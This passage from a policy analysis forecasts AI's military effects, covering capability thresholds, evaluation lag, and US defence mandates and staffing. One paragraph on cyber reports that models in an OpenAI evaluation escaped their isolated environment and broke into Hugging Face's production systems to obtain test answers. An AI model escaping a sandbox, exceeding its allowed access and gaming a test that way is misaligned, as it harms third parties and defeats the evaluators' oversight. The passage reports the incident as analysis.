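If a skill improves predictably, modest military effects so far don't imply modest effects in future. A sceptic who forecasts modest effects would have to show that progress on military tasks is slow, which poor results today don't establish. The evidence on messy work is mixed. Naam's data from inside OpenAI show slow growth, but over only four months. METR's 2025 paper found that models did worse on messier software tasks but improved on them about as fast as on tidier ones.

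If the skill has an all-or-nothing threshold, a poor record is hardly evidence at all, because the sceptic and the most worried analyst should both expect one. Under the assumptions in the table of attempts, a model a year away from succeeding half the time would still fail about 999 times in 1,000.

A record of failure matters more when skills arrive abruptly. Suppose an analyst thinks each release is equally likely to have a 5 per cent or a 35 per cent chance of bringing the skill, an average of 20 per cent. After three releases without it, the lower rate looks more plausible, and the chance for the next release falls to about 12 per cent. That reduction is real, but not enough to base a defence policy on. If the pace of progress has changed, the old record could make the forecast too low or too high, because progress could have sped up or slowed down.

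The sceptic's better argument is that military success needs many things a model can't supply, which is true however models improve. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* accepts that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people across the board, could make smarter decisions and would certainly make faster ones, but argues that political and military realities limit the value of both. Suppose an operation also requires good intelligence, access to the target, timely authorisation and an enemy who has not adapted, and these conditions all hold 30 per cent of the time. Raising the model's own success rate from 20 to 95 per cent would raise the operation's from 6 to about 29 per cent, and no model could raise it above 30.

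I find this persuasive as an argument that the effect has a ceiling, but the effect can still be large. In the example, the operation succeeds almost five times as often. The other requirements also differ greatly between actors. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* compares them to a ladder on which every actor starts with some rungs, such as money, staff or infrastructure, and AI adds some of the missing ones. AI cannot give an amateur enriched uranium, but a state with scientists and a civilian nuclear industry may lack mainly specialised knowledge, which AI could help to supply. A sceptic who reasons from how much AI helps amateurs will therefore underestimate how much it helps states.

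Biology provides the best-measured example of the gap between test results and practical effects. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But in a laboratory trial with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether people completed the work. A forecaster who extrapolated from the written protocols would have predicted an improvement in laboratory work that the trial did not find.

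That distance is shorter in cyber, because the whole operation takes place on computers. In May, AISI said its results did not show how models would fare against defended, real-world systems. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the production systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to get answers to the test. The incident shows that a model can carry an attack beyond the test without anyone telling it to, so the sceptic's argument is weakest in cyber. But one incident can't establish a success rate, and a company's servers are not a military network.

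Even if an AI model that exceeded human cognition appeared overnight, armed forces would still have to obtain it, connect it to their systems and learn when to trust it. Some writers overlook this delay and treat a gain in ability as an immediate change in war. Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, expects such AI to bring "immediate and total disruption" to strategic thought. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, is sceptical of the excitement and notes that definitions of AGI vary widely. The complaint is fair because nobody can check a forecast of something undefined.

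War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* objects to a similar policy choice between gradual AI adoption and a complete redesign of the US military around AI. Forecasts with probabilities allow a middle course. A ministry can pay now for measures that are worthwhile in every case, such as replacing old encryption, and commit in advance to funding more expensive ones if a specified test result appears.

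### Company thresholds and official mandates

Many frontier developers have promised to choose their safeguards according to measured capabilities. A capability threshold reduces the need for a forecast, because the developer acts when a test shows that a model has crossed it. But safeguards take time to prepare, and models improve in the meantime. If $\Delta$ is the time between tests plus the time needed to respond, the alarm has to go off at

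$$h_{\text{alarm}} = h_{\text{danger}} \times 2^{-\Delta/\tau}$$

Suppose a ministry regards a 167-hour software horizon as dangerous, tests models every three months and needs another six months to prepare. If it set its alarm at 167 hours, it could be ready nine months too late. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the ministry should set the alarm at about 30 hours, which the best public models have nearly reached. If the horizon doubles every 7 months, it could wait until nearly 70 hours.

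A margin of this kind does not help with a skill that emerges abruptly, because the skill may be missing from one model and fully present in the next. The developer can then only test each model before release and hold it back if the skill appears, which works only if it tests for the right skill. One company's threshold also does not restrain its rivals. A company's announcement that it has crossed a threshold is still useful to analysts, because it gives them a date from which to estimate how soon others will follow.

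Slow tests can cancel out the benefit of any threshold. According to the CSET explainer, researchers took almost a year after GPT-4's release to design and run trials of its usefulness for planning biological attacks. At today's pace, the length of software tasks that AI can complete grows tenfold in a year. The explainer is a sound guide to the dispute, and it warns policymakers that forecasts of benchmark scores don't predict real-world effects. But its main recommendation is more research, so an official who has to make a decision this year gets little help with what to assume in the meantime.

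The UK's public practice is the most useful to forecasters. AISI publishes its doubling times, revises them openly and explains how its token limit affects them. It is also building tests with active defences. CSIS recommends that CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, work with the Department of Defense and other agencies on tests that compare what novices, experts, organisations and states can achieve with and without a model. These tests would address the sceptic's best argument directly by measuring how much difference the model makes to each group.

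CAISI's legal position was still unsettled in June, when a House committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The White House has since created a task force to carry out its September accord with six developers. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that the Director of National Intelligence may let industry leaders set up their own body for safety and security standards. Whoever runs the tests, defence analysts will need partial scores, token budgets and results for each checkpoint, because a verdict of "below the threshold" would leave out most of the evidence that separates the four cases.

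*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), part of the annual US defence act, required the Secretary of Defense to establish an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026, co-chaired by the Deputy Secretary and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must analyse the forecast trajectory of advanced AI "across multiple time horizons", assess what adversaries may do with it, and develop a policy for systems more advanced than any that exist. It must meet at least every three months and report to Congress by 31 January 2027, with an unclassified version for the public. By early December there was little public sign of the committee's work.

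Quarterly meetings suit the present pace, since horizons grow by a little under 80 per cent in three months. A single report does not, because if the current trend holds, horizons will grow about eightfold between the January deadline and 31 December 2027, when the committee's mandate ends. The law does not require the committee to give probabilities or to check its forecasts against results later, and it repeatedly uses the term "artificial general intelligence" without defining it. The committee could fix all of this itself by naming a few specific tasks, giving the probability that AI will be able to do each by a certain date, and publishing the score a year later.

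Other provisions are more about the systems the Pentagon uses than those it may face. Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes a team that will write department-wide standards for testing AI models, and a task force that will build isolated environments for experiments. Under *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), the team has until 2028 to assess major systems. At 3.6 months per doubling, developers will have replaced several generations of models by then. An amendment submitted to the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) in June would add preparation for AGI to the duties of the Pentagon's chief AI officer.

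Staffing may limit all of this more than the wording of the law does. The Pentagon office that has overseen responsible use of AI since 2022 had filled just three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to a GAO audit reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).
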